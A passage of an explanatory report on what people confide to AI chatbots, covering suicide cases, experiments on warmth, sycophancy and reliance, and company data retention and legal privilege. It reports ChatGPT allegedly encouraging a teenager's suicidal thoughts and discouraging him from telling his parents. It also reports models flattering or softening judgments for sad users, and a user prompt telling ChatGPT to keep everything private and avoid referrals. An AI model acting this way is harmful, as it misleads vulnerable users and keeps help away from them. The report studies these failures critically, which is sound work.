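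The question covered anything a person had told a chatbot but kept from even one colleague, friend, parent or clinician. Someone who asks for help with a job application before telling her colleagues that she wants to leave would count, even if her husband and all her friends know. People keep things from one person much more often than they keep them from everyone, but DuckDuckGo's own summary doesn't clearly distinguish the two. In one place, DuckDuckGo reports that 43 per cent of parents who use AI have told it something they have "never shared with another person". In another, it reports that the same 43 per cent have told it something they never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child.

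A marketing survey, Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, found that 52 per cent of respondents had told AI something they "would not tell a human". This question sounds stricter than DuckDuckGo's, yet more people said yes. One reason may be that people had to imagine a conversation to say what they "would not" tell a human, while DuckDuckGo asked about information they had withheld.

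Neither figure measures how much harm the secrets could do. In a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, people described in their own words what they tell AI and not other people. (The survey is also called *The Rise of AI Companions*, but it is separate from the study of donated companion chats.) One person sings to it, and another tells it about bodily functions and "things I don't want to bother other people with". A third gives it full details of "the ills I have done", and expects that people would not understand and would be judgmental. All three tell AI things they keep from people, but only the third has an obvious reason to fear a leak.

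These comments at least support the idea that people confide in machines because they fear judgment. Not wanting to be a burden is a different motive. Someone can be sure that her friends would be kind and still not want to ring them again at midnight, but even a formal chatbot won't get tired of her.

### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Case reports can show in detail what one person told a chatbot and hid from everyone else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, became anxious and depressed in the autumn of 2024 and moved in with her parents. She died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found on her laptop that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the nearly 1,800-page log to NPR for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

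Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, which her therapist did not know about. Reiley wrote in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), that in December, two months before her death, Rottenberg told her parents she was suicidal but played it down. Neither they nor her best friend knew how bad it was. The reasons people commonly give in surveys for turning to chatbots don't explain this secrecy well. She had a therapist, so she did not lack access to care, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has suffered from it himself. Both Reiley and Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, saw signs of deep shame. Reiley said that her daughter had been successful and saw falling apart as evidence of failure.

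The chatbot was ordinary ChatGPT, which Rottenberg mostly used for recipes, cover letters and puppy names. She made it more intimate herself, using a popular Reddit prompt that turned it into a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*, the prompt also included instructions not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. ChatGPT still recommended a therapist and the 988 crisis line. Her use of the prompt suggests that she wanted to confide before she made the interface intimate. But in an interview with Hepburn, Reiley described a gradual change from questions about recipes to fitness, then self-help, and then "what's wrong with me?" Months of casual use may have made ChatGPT seem like a natural place to ask that question. We can't tell from one log whether she would have written the same things to a more formal program.

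The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, began in a similar way. Tuquero (2025) reports that he started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and later began to confide in it. In March he wrote, "You're my only friend, to be honest". His parents are suing OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. OpenAI called his death tragic but denied responsibility.

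In both cases, people started using a chatbot for everyday tasks and later confided in it. This is weak evidence about why they confided in it, because nearly everyone starts with everyday tasks and most people presumably never confide anything of this kind. Such cases also become public because someone has died and left a log that the family can read. If a man tells a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and then tells his sister, newspapers are unlikely to hear of it. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats, so a few deaths can't show whether confiding in a chatbot raises or lowers the risk.

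### New disclosures or diverted ones

Rottenberg might otherwise have told nobody how bad things were. Her family had already searched her journals and voice memos without finding an explanation, so she seems to have told ChatGPT things she had not put even in a diary. *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an "emotional sanctuary" for mental health* (Dolan, 2025) reports on interviews in which many users described a chatbot as a refuge and said it gave them insight. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) gives a survey researcher's view that chatbots may help make up for a shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound.

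Reiley thinks instead that her daughter told ChatGPT things she would otherwise have told people. She told NPR that if her daughter had not used it regularly, there would probably have been "more spillover into her relationships with real people", and her daughter might still be alive. In her New York Times essay, she wrote that "Harry didn't kill Sophie" but that AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". Her view is plausible, because someone who has just had a kind reply may feel less need to wake her parents. But nobody can know what Rottenberg would have done without ChatGPT, and people can hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist without a chatbot's help.

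On either reading, nobody who could have helped learned how much Rottenberg had told ChatGPT. Whiteside criticizes ChatGPT for never exploring why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and for not helping her find a way to talk about her struggles with the therapist or her parents. A chatbot that did this well might lead users to tell someone who could help, whether they would otherwise have told nobody or had confided in the chatbot instead of a person.

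Surveys give mixed evidence on whether AI replaces human help. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for it. Among Ueda's respondents, people in counselling had 2.14 times the odds of using AI for support, compared with people who had never had counselling. But in KFF's poll, only 42 per cent of those who used AI for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional, though some may not have needed to and others may not have been able to get an appointment. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* found that students treated AI as an addition to therapy, while other adults treated it as a substitute.

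Ueda asked directly whether people were substituting AI for professional care. Of the AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28 per cent said they had gone less often since they started using AI, and 14 per cent said they had gone more often. Many of those who went less often had already stopped treatment, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Among people still in treatment, the pattern reversed, with 16 per cent saying they went less often and 26 per cent more often. About half of the heavy users said they went less often, but there were only 83 of them, and they were relying on memory.

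McBain and colleagues report that 63 per cent of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they had used it. This does not mean that they had kept their mental health problems secret. The figure includes, for example, a girl whose mother knows all about her depression but not that she discussed it with ChatGPT.

Most of these surveys would also have missed what happened to Rottenberg. She had a therapist, lived with her parents and was close to her best friend, so she would have appeared to use AI in addition to plenty of human support. To detect diversion, researchers would have to ask what people leave out with their therapists and families, and whether they leave out more after they start confiding in a chatbot.

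## Experiments on closeness and reliance on AI answers

Researchers have to measure reliance separately from disclosure, because evidence that an interface gets people to reveal secrets doesn't show that it makes them follow bad advice. For example, a woman can tell a chatbot all about her affair and then ignore its advice to confess, while a man who reveals nothing about himself can ask how many painkillers he may safely take in a day and then follow the answer.

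Researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them, record whether people check an answer elsewhere, or ask people later whether they acted on the advice. Planted errors test overreliance most directly, but rejecting a correct answer, or underreliance, can also do harm. Checking is harder to interpret, since someone may open a web page without reading it. Acting on advice matters most in real life, but nobody can say for certain whether a chatbot was wrong to advise someone to leave a job. The ChatGPT log study measured how often users took up a suggestion within the conversation, which is a weaker measure than any of these.

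### Warm words and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, predicted that a warm conversational style would make people agree more with a chatbot and so increase overreliance. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot's answer was right for half the questions and wrong for the other half, chosen at random for each person.

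The researchers also randomly assigned each person a neutral or a warm chatbot. Both gave the same information, but the warm one began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The questions were ones that chatbots often get wrong. For example, one asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century. The wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is not a man-eater, although it spreads a deadly disease.

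People could check the answers however they liked. There was a search button below the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Each question carried a small bonus.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who used the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = 0.030). Under the fitted model, a typical participant would accept a wrong answer about 35 per cent of the time from the neutral chatbot and 53 per cent of the time from the warm one. These estimates are imprecise, because the data are consistent with anything from almost no increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold increase.

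Yazan and colleagues think warmth matters most when people are unsure. A wrong answer often conflicts with what people find elsewhere, and a friendly manner may persuade them to side with the chatbot. But the odds of agreement were also about 1.9 times as high with the warm chatbot when it was right (p = 0.057). That result just misses the usual threshold for significance and the result for wrong answers crosses it, but the effects are almost the same size. Perhaps warmth makes people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

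Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had two other wrong options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

Warmth also didn't affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking seemed to be mostly a habit, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and one explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers, though consulting other AI tools did. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

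Some features of the experiment may have hidden part of the effect. People rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.78 out of 7, against 5.66 for the warm one), so the contrast was small. The researchers also excluded anyone who accepted all six answers and finished within five minutes. These people may have been careless, but extreme overreliance would produce the same behavior. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually trusting or patient.

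More importantly for the question of disclosure, the experiment used trivia questions. Nobody told the chatbot anything personal, and a mistake cost only ten pence. The results show that a friendly manner can make people accept more errors within minutes, but the experiment didn't test what happens after someone has spent an evening talking to a chatbot about a divorce.

### The same text as a chat or a reference page

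A chatbot's answers may also seem more believable because they arrive in a conversation. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,222 people were given identical text in different formats. Some watched a video of ChatGPT typing it out, some heard the voice assistant Alexa read it aloud, and others read it as a Wikipedia entry. Half the texts contained deliberate errors. One correctly advised making loud noises on meeting a wolf, but gave the wrong reason, that this would keep the wolf from noticing you.

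People found the text more credible when it came from ChatGPT or Alexa than when it came from Wikipedia. They were also worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when they listened to Alexa. The evidence is less consistent for typed chat with ChatGPT, where people were worse at spotting errors than with Wikipedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but not reliably so in the first (p = 0.212).

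Brand names can't explain these results, because removing them in the second experiment made no difference. People's general opinions of the sources can't explain them either, because participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than either kind of assistant. Someone who considers Wikipedia more trustworthy than ChatGPT may still be more likely to believe a particular mistake when ChatGPT makes it.

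Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found something similar with medical claims. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The false texts promoted drinking urine as a therapy and claimed that most people with high blood pressure don't need medication. People rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

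| Presentation | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format reliably affected how credible people found the false texts, but not the true ones, with a moderate difference between the article and the ChatGPT conversation for false texts (d of about 0.45). In every format, people on average still found the false texts less credible than the true ones, and average ratings for false texts stayed below the neutral midpoint of 3.

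The forum's high rating suggests that people weren't simply impressed by artificial intelligence. Reading what looks like one person helping another may make people less critical, whether the helper is human or not. But the formats also differed in other ways, since the forum post carried a username that hinted at medical expertise and the article had a photograph. In both studies, people only watched, heard or read someone else's exchange, so they had no relationship with the chatbot that could have made them trust it. Rating a claim as credible also doesn't mean someone would act on it, for example by stopping their blood pressure tablets.

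### Following advice about one's own life

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, came closer to real decisions. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, 59.5 per cent said they had followed them.

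People did not seem more cautious when the stakes were higher. Software graded how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each suggestion was, and people reported following more than 60 per cent of even the high-stakes ones. Among those who rated their own problem as very severe, 62 per cent followed the advice. People may be too trusting, but those with severe problems also have more reason to act.

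The trial doesn't show overreliance, because the advice was mostly sound. Software checked every reply and replaced any with potentially harmful advice before people saw it, though only 0.09 per cent of replies contained such advice. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and some may have wanted to appear consistent. The trial didn't compare the chatbot's advice with advice from a friend, a leaflet or a more formal chatbot, so the high figure can't be attributed to closeness. The advice also did people little lasting good, since their well-being at the follow-up was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

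Everyone in the trial had answered questions about themselves and their problem beforehand, but the researchers gave these answers to the chatbot in only half of the advice conversations. The rate at which people followed the advice rose from 73.6 per cent without the personal information to 77.7 per cent with it, although the increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 percentage points. Both groups had revealed the same things on the questionnaire, so disclosure itself can't explain the difference. The chatbot probably gave advice that better suited people's circumstances, and they sensibly followed it more often. In *Tailored to you*, personalising the chatbot did not seem to make people more comfortable asking it for advice.

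### How earlier disclosures change the reply

A person's disclosures also affect what the chatbot writes back. This is hard to study in ordinary conversations because someone who has just described a breakdown usually keeps talking about it, so the chatbot may be responding only to the latest message. *Beyond Small Talk* introduces TraDE (Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation), a method that keeps the latest message the same and changes what came before it.

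A language model plays the user and follows a planned sequence of disclosure levels. One conversation might move gradually from public facts to emotional vulnerability, while another stays at the most vulnerable level throughout. The researchers then add the same message to both and compare the replies. They tested four models and had all of them except GPT-5.6 Sol grade every reply on 26 kinds of behaviour.

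Replies to the same message differed by more than chance would explain in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3 per cent). They differed most often in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing a situation, which the paper calls framing (18 of 32 comparisons).

The 18 differences show how often the conversation history affected framing, but not that it pushed every model in the same direction or made the models more agreeable after deep disclosure. In one example, the user said they were concentrating on work and climbing. After a conversation that had deepened gradually, Qwen3-32B praised this as "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After one that had been deeply emotional from the start, it called this a "shield" against what the user was really feeling. Here, more deep disclosure led to a more challenging reply because the model had more material with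 which to question the user's account.

Neither the order of the disclosures nor the depth of the most personal one made much difference to the replies. The replies changed far more often (in 20.4 per cent of comparisons) when the researchers varied both how deep the disclosures were and how many turns the user spent at that depth. The researchers did not separate those two factors or rule out that recent disclosures matter more than older ones.

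The effects also outlasted the vulnerable part of the conversation. The researchers compared a conversation that became vulnerable and then returned to everyday facts with one that stayed superficial throughout. They found 38 differences at the end of the vulnerable part, and 30 were still detectable after four superficial turns, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58 per cent of its original size. In one case, a user who had mentioned panic attacks later discussed a schedule, then said they had to find the instructions for a project. GPT-5.6 Sol advised them to stop if the search started another panic attack, and to ask a trusted adult for help. This advice isn't sycophantic, though some users would find it thoughtful and others intrusive.

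The researchers also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in an existing collection of conversations. All eight were more validating and more inclined to agree than the human supporters, whichever path the disclosures took. Results on framing were mixed, and some models challenged users more than the humans did. The controlled conversations involved no real users, so the study can't show whether anyone would believe or act on these replies.

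### Sad users and softer judgments

Telling a chatbot about a feeling has a more consistent effect on its answers than a long history of disclosure. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models first judged each post as a story about someone else, then replied to it as if the user had written it. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, told nobody, and pushed the jury towards a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when it judged the post as someone else's story. When the same model replied as if the writer were a user who had been feeling sad, it wrote, "It's understandable that you might feel a sense of satisfaction".

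When they addressed the user, the models withheld between 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 per cent (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments they had made about a third person. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers explicitly asked for an assessment of the stranger but sent the user's post without a question, and a polite listener may not offer an unrequested judgment.

The test of emotion avoids that problem by comparing replies to the same post with and without a note about the user's recent mood. When the note described the user as lonely, the rate at which the models withheld criticism rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points, but joy also raised it by 7.8, so more than half of the effect of loneliness might come from mentioning any feeling at all.

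When Li and colleagues repeated the test with 400 unpopular opinions, the models mostly avoided taking a position, rather than flattering the user, if they knew the user was unhappy. GPT-4o had originally disagreed with only about 40 of the opinions, and the share of these on which it avoided taking a position was 57.9 percentage points higher when the user was distressed. An evasive answer may be kind to someone who wants comfort, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to apologise.

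The way a user's feeling reaches the model can also matter. Claude withheld noticeably more criticism when the user had mentioned the feeling in the conversation (16 points more for distress), but its answers changed little when background instructions described the user's mood, as a memory feature might. A person who confides in a chatbot directly could therefore get a less critical answer than one whose mood the system has only stored.

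### Training a model to be warm

Developers can make a model more agreeable even if the user discloses nothing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

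| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

Users' expressions of closeness to the model did not significantly affect its extra errors. Closeness and sadness often go together in real conversations, but a user who writes "I feel like you really know me" may get a less misleading answer than one who writes that everything is going wrong.

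Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the training process alone can't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had weaker and less consistent effects.

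A stronger instruction may have a large effect, though. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model agreed with 93 per cent of statements on selected topics when the prompt set up a casual conversation with a friend. It agreed with 5 per cent when given no such role, and with 2 per cent when told to act as an expert giving an honest assessment. Asking for honesty invites a different answer, but agreement was almost as low with the neutral prompt, which didn't ask for it.

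The friendlier versions in Kirk's month-long trial were also more sycophantic. But most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and developers can work on the problem directly, as Anthropic has with relationship advice.

### From intimacy to reliance

These findings suggest a possible chain in which an intimate interface leads people to disclose more, their disclosures make the model's answers more agreeable, and agreeable answers make people rely on the model more.

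The best evidence for the last step is a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but increased their trust in the AI and dependence on it. Cheng told HealthDay (*Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026) that "by default" AI advice does not tell people they are wrong.

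Luettgau and colleagues, however, found no link between how sycophantic a conversation was overall and whether people later followed the advice. Flattery was associated with following the advice more, but only in an exploratory analysis. The researchers had not assigned flattery at random, and people who invite compliments may also be more eager to act. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* likewise links students' impressions of a sycophantic AI with dependence on it, but dependent students may see the AI differently.

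| Possible link | Evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate interface leads to more disclosure | Experiments on pages, chatbot style and memory | Tested with real people; effects small and inconsistent |
| Mentioning a feeling leads to softer or less accurate answers | Li and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Tested on models with prepared messages |
| A history of deep disclosure leads to more agreeable answers | *Beyond Small Talk* | Tested with simulated users; answers change, but not always towards agreement |
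| Agreeable answers lead to more reliance | Cheng and colleagues; Luettgau and colleagues | Tested for trust and dependence; no overall link with following advice |
| A warm manner makes people accept more wrong answers | Yazan and colleagues | Tested on trivia; one imprecise result |
| Personal information makes people follow advice more | Luettgau and colleagues | Tested on mostly sound advice; small effect |
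| An intimate interface leads to overreliance because people disclose more | None of these experiments | Inferred |

Even if every step in the chain is real, the chain's total effect could be tiny. In a simple model where each step affects only the next, the correlations multiply. Three steps with correlations of 0.3 would give a correlation of 0.027 between the interface and reliance, too small for most experiments to detect.

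Warmth could do more harm even if people disclose nothing, because it may make a model wrong more often and make people more likely to believe its errors. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and people accept 35 per cent of those errors, or 70. If a warm version's error rate is 7.4 percentage points higher, it gets 274 wrong, and if people accept 53 per cent of those, they accept about 145. This calculation combines results from different models and questions, and the 53 per cent is very uncertain. But it suggests that a modest loss of accuracy and a modest gain in trust could together double the number of errors people accept.

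To test the whole chain, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a warm or a formal chatbot, let them describe a real problem, and see whether they accept an error in the reply. The error would have to be harmless, such as the wrong opening hours for a clinic, because researchers could not ethically tell a heavy drinker that it is safe to stop overnight. But people may check a clinic's hours more readily than they question what a chatbot says about their marriage.

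## Company, court and legal records: how private these conversations are

Disclosing something to a chatbot can harm a person even if they ignore everything it tells them, because a company has a copy of their words and other people may be able to get it. The chat window gives little hint of this, and looks much the same whether the company will delete the conversation in three days or keep a version of it for five years.

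### What the companies keep and read

The table compares the personal versions of three chatbots. Companies often revise their policies, so each entry gives the policy's date or, for an undated help page, a month when the page had that wording.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days (May 2026) | 18 months unless the user chooses another period (June 2026) | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years without the user's identity if the user allows training (July 2026) |
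| When staff or contractors may read them | For abuse or security, support, legal matters, and training unless the user opts out (October 2026) | To improve quality and for safety; they see a subset of chats (August 2026) | For training, if the user allows it (August 2026); after feedback or to enforce the rules (undated) |
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out (October 2026) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on (August 2026) | If the user allows it; flagged chats may also train safety systems (August 2026) |
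| Advertising | Chats help select ads on the Free and Go plans (October 2026) | Not used for ads (August 2026) | Training data not used for marketing (August 2026) |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training or ads; kept up to 30 days (October 2026) | No training; kept 72 hours (August 2026) | No training; kept 30 days (November 2026) |

These documents set out what the companies allow themselves to do, so they don't show how often employees open chats. Most also have exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company keep deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons.

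A company may keep a chat after the user deletes it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), chats that human reviewers have seen are kept for up to three years, even if deleted. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a similar step, along with tools that filter or obscure sensitive details. These measures help, but the details in a conversation can still identify someone. For example, the man with the vodka might be identifiable if he named his children's school, even with his e-mail address removed.

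According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a chat for up to two years if its software flags it as breaking the rules, and keeps the software's scores for up to seven years. A conversation about a crime is presumably more likely to be flagged than one about a recipe, so the disclosures that would do the most damage if exposed may also be kept the longest and be the most likely to be read by a person.

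People who rate an answer can also share more than they expect, because pressing a thumbs-up button probably feels more like a gesture in conversation than like handing over a transcript. If a Gemini user who has turned "Keep Activity" off submits feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats along with it and may keep them for three years. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years.

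OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used", Google gives similar advice about confidential information, and Anthropic recommends care with health records. But these warnings are on help and policy pages, which people are unlikely to see while they are chatting. In John's experiment, looking at phishing e-mails cancelled the devil page's effect, so a warning in the chat window might work better than the same words on a help page.

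### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company selects ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, past chats and memories. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never see the conversations. PPC Land reports that since a policy change in April 2026, advertisers have been able to tell OpenAI what a user bought from them.

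OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), dated November 20, bars ads from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious illness, financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The man's conversation about his drinking should therefore carry no ads. But to apply this rule, OpenAI's software has to recognise that someone is grieving or dependent. The rule also covers where an ad appears, not whether an earlier conversation can help select an ad shown elsewhere.

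Meta went further when it announced that, from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads and other content on its platforms (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month at the time. According to Tech.co's *Meta Will Start Using Your AI Chats to Target Ads at You*, someone who tells the chatbot they like pizza might then see pizza ads on Instagram, and users cannot opt out. Meta excludes some subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. It would presumably exclude the man's drinking as a health matter, but it's less clear whether it would exclude a remark about losing his job.

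The Electronic Privacy Information Center and 35 other organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the practice. They argue in their *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension* that the practice conflicts with a 2020 order the commission secured against Facebook.

### Temporary and incognito chats

Companies keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for a few days or weeks, although the label suggests that the conversation ends when the window closes. The chat does not appear in the user's history, and the company does not train its models on it. Google's human reviewers may still help check temporary chats for safety.

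A temporary chat may still feel like talking to someone who knows the user. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a personalised version that draws on the user's existing memories. Even with personalisation off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This reduces privacy, but it could lead to a safer answer for someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts the week before.

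On a company's Team or Enterprise plan, the data that account owners can export includes Claude's incognito chats, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Yet the mode's ghost icon and black border are strong cues that the conversation is private. An employee who uses incognito mode to ask about a drinking problem could therefore be leaving a record that the employer can search.

Meta has made the strongest promise. Its *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes an Incognito Chat that "no one — not even Meta" can read. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, messages go to a sealed environment on Meta's servers, which keep no record afterwards. The system is supposed to make reading the messages impossible, rather than rely on a promise not to read them.

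Outsiders can't yet be sure that Meta AI's Incognito Chat works as Meta says. Meta says people can verify the system through public logs, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that a security firm examined 40 sections of those logs in May 2026 and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 not set up. This casts doubt on the checking system, but it isn't evidence that Meta can read the chats. The mode also can't protect chats from being captured in a screenshot or read by someone else who picks up the phone.

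Bad answers are also harder to discover when a chat leaves no record. Sophie Rottenberg's family learned what she had told ChatGPT only because the log was still on her laptop.

### Shared links

Some private conversations have become public because their users shared them. In July 2026, people found shared Claude conversations in Google's search results, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). The users had created the links on purpose, but they may not have expected strangers to find them through a search engine. DuckDuckGo reports that leaked chats from Claude and other chatbots have revealed full names, addresses and identity numbers.

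A share button may reassure people in the same way as the publishing controls that Brandimarte and colleagues tested, without letting people decide who sees the conversation later.

### Police and courts

OpenAI's policy allows it to give users' information to government authorities when the law requires it. The policy also lets OpenAI disclose information to prevent illegal activity, to protect people's safety, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert about a serious safety concern.

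A court can also require a company to keep conversations it has promised to delete, even when the users are not involved in the lawsuit. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve users' chats. OpenAI told users that it was challenging the order but had to comply in the meantime.

Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation that describes chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". According to Tech Times UK, the investigation highlighted a dozen legal proceedings over two years in which chat logs appeared in public court records. A dozen is very few among more than a billion users, though many logs must reach investigators without appearing in a public file. In many of these cases, investigators took the logs from the user's device, so a stricter policy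 at the AI company would have made no difference.

In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25 per cent of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 53 per cent did not know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. These answers are harder to exaggerate than the survey's answers about secrets.

Companies can argue that users agreed to have their conversations shared. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms that "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. If the court accepts this argument, a policy that a user never read could defeat her claim that she expected privacy.

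### Lawyers, therapists and chatbots

In the United States, attorney–client privilege usually prevents a court from forcing people to reveal what they told their lawyer in confidence. The first prominent test of whether it covers conversations with a chatbot was *United States v. Heppner*. According to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with securities fraud, had used Claude to analyse his legal situation and outline a defence. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these conversations when it searched his home.

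Heppner's lawyers argued that he had given Claude information he learned from them, that he was preparing to talk to them, and that he later showed them the results. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him, and the written opinion is dated February 17, 2026 (HSF Kramer, 2026). For privilege to apply, a communication must be between client and lawyer, kept confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. According to Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI*, Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and probably all three. He also denied protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a legal case.

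The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the court left open what would happen if a lawyer had told the client to use the AI, if the tool had not been open to the public, or if the provider had a different privacy policy. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, so a business account may not be enough to protect the conversation.

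A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion about a person who had used ChatGPT while representing themselves. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* identifies the case as *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court also held that privilege covered consulting ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. For now, protection may depend on which judge hears the case and whether the user had a lawyer.

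Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed because, by its reasoning, a defendant could lose his privilege merely for using an AI translator. They also argue that it threatens the legal help AI can give. Their objection is strongest for people who can't afford a lawyer, who have nobody else to ask and are the least likely to know about the risk.

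A problem similar to the one in *Heppner* arises when people use chatbots for therapy. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with licensed psychotherapists, reasoning that patients would not speak frankly if a court might later hear what they said. Chatbots have no licence, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed giving conversations with AI protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because she can't afford therapy arguably deserves as much protection as someone who can pay.

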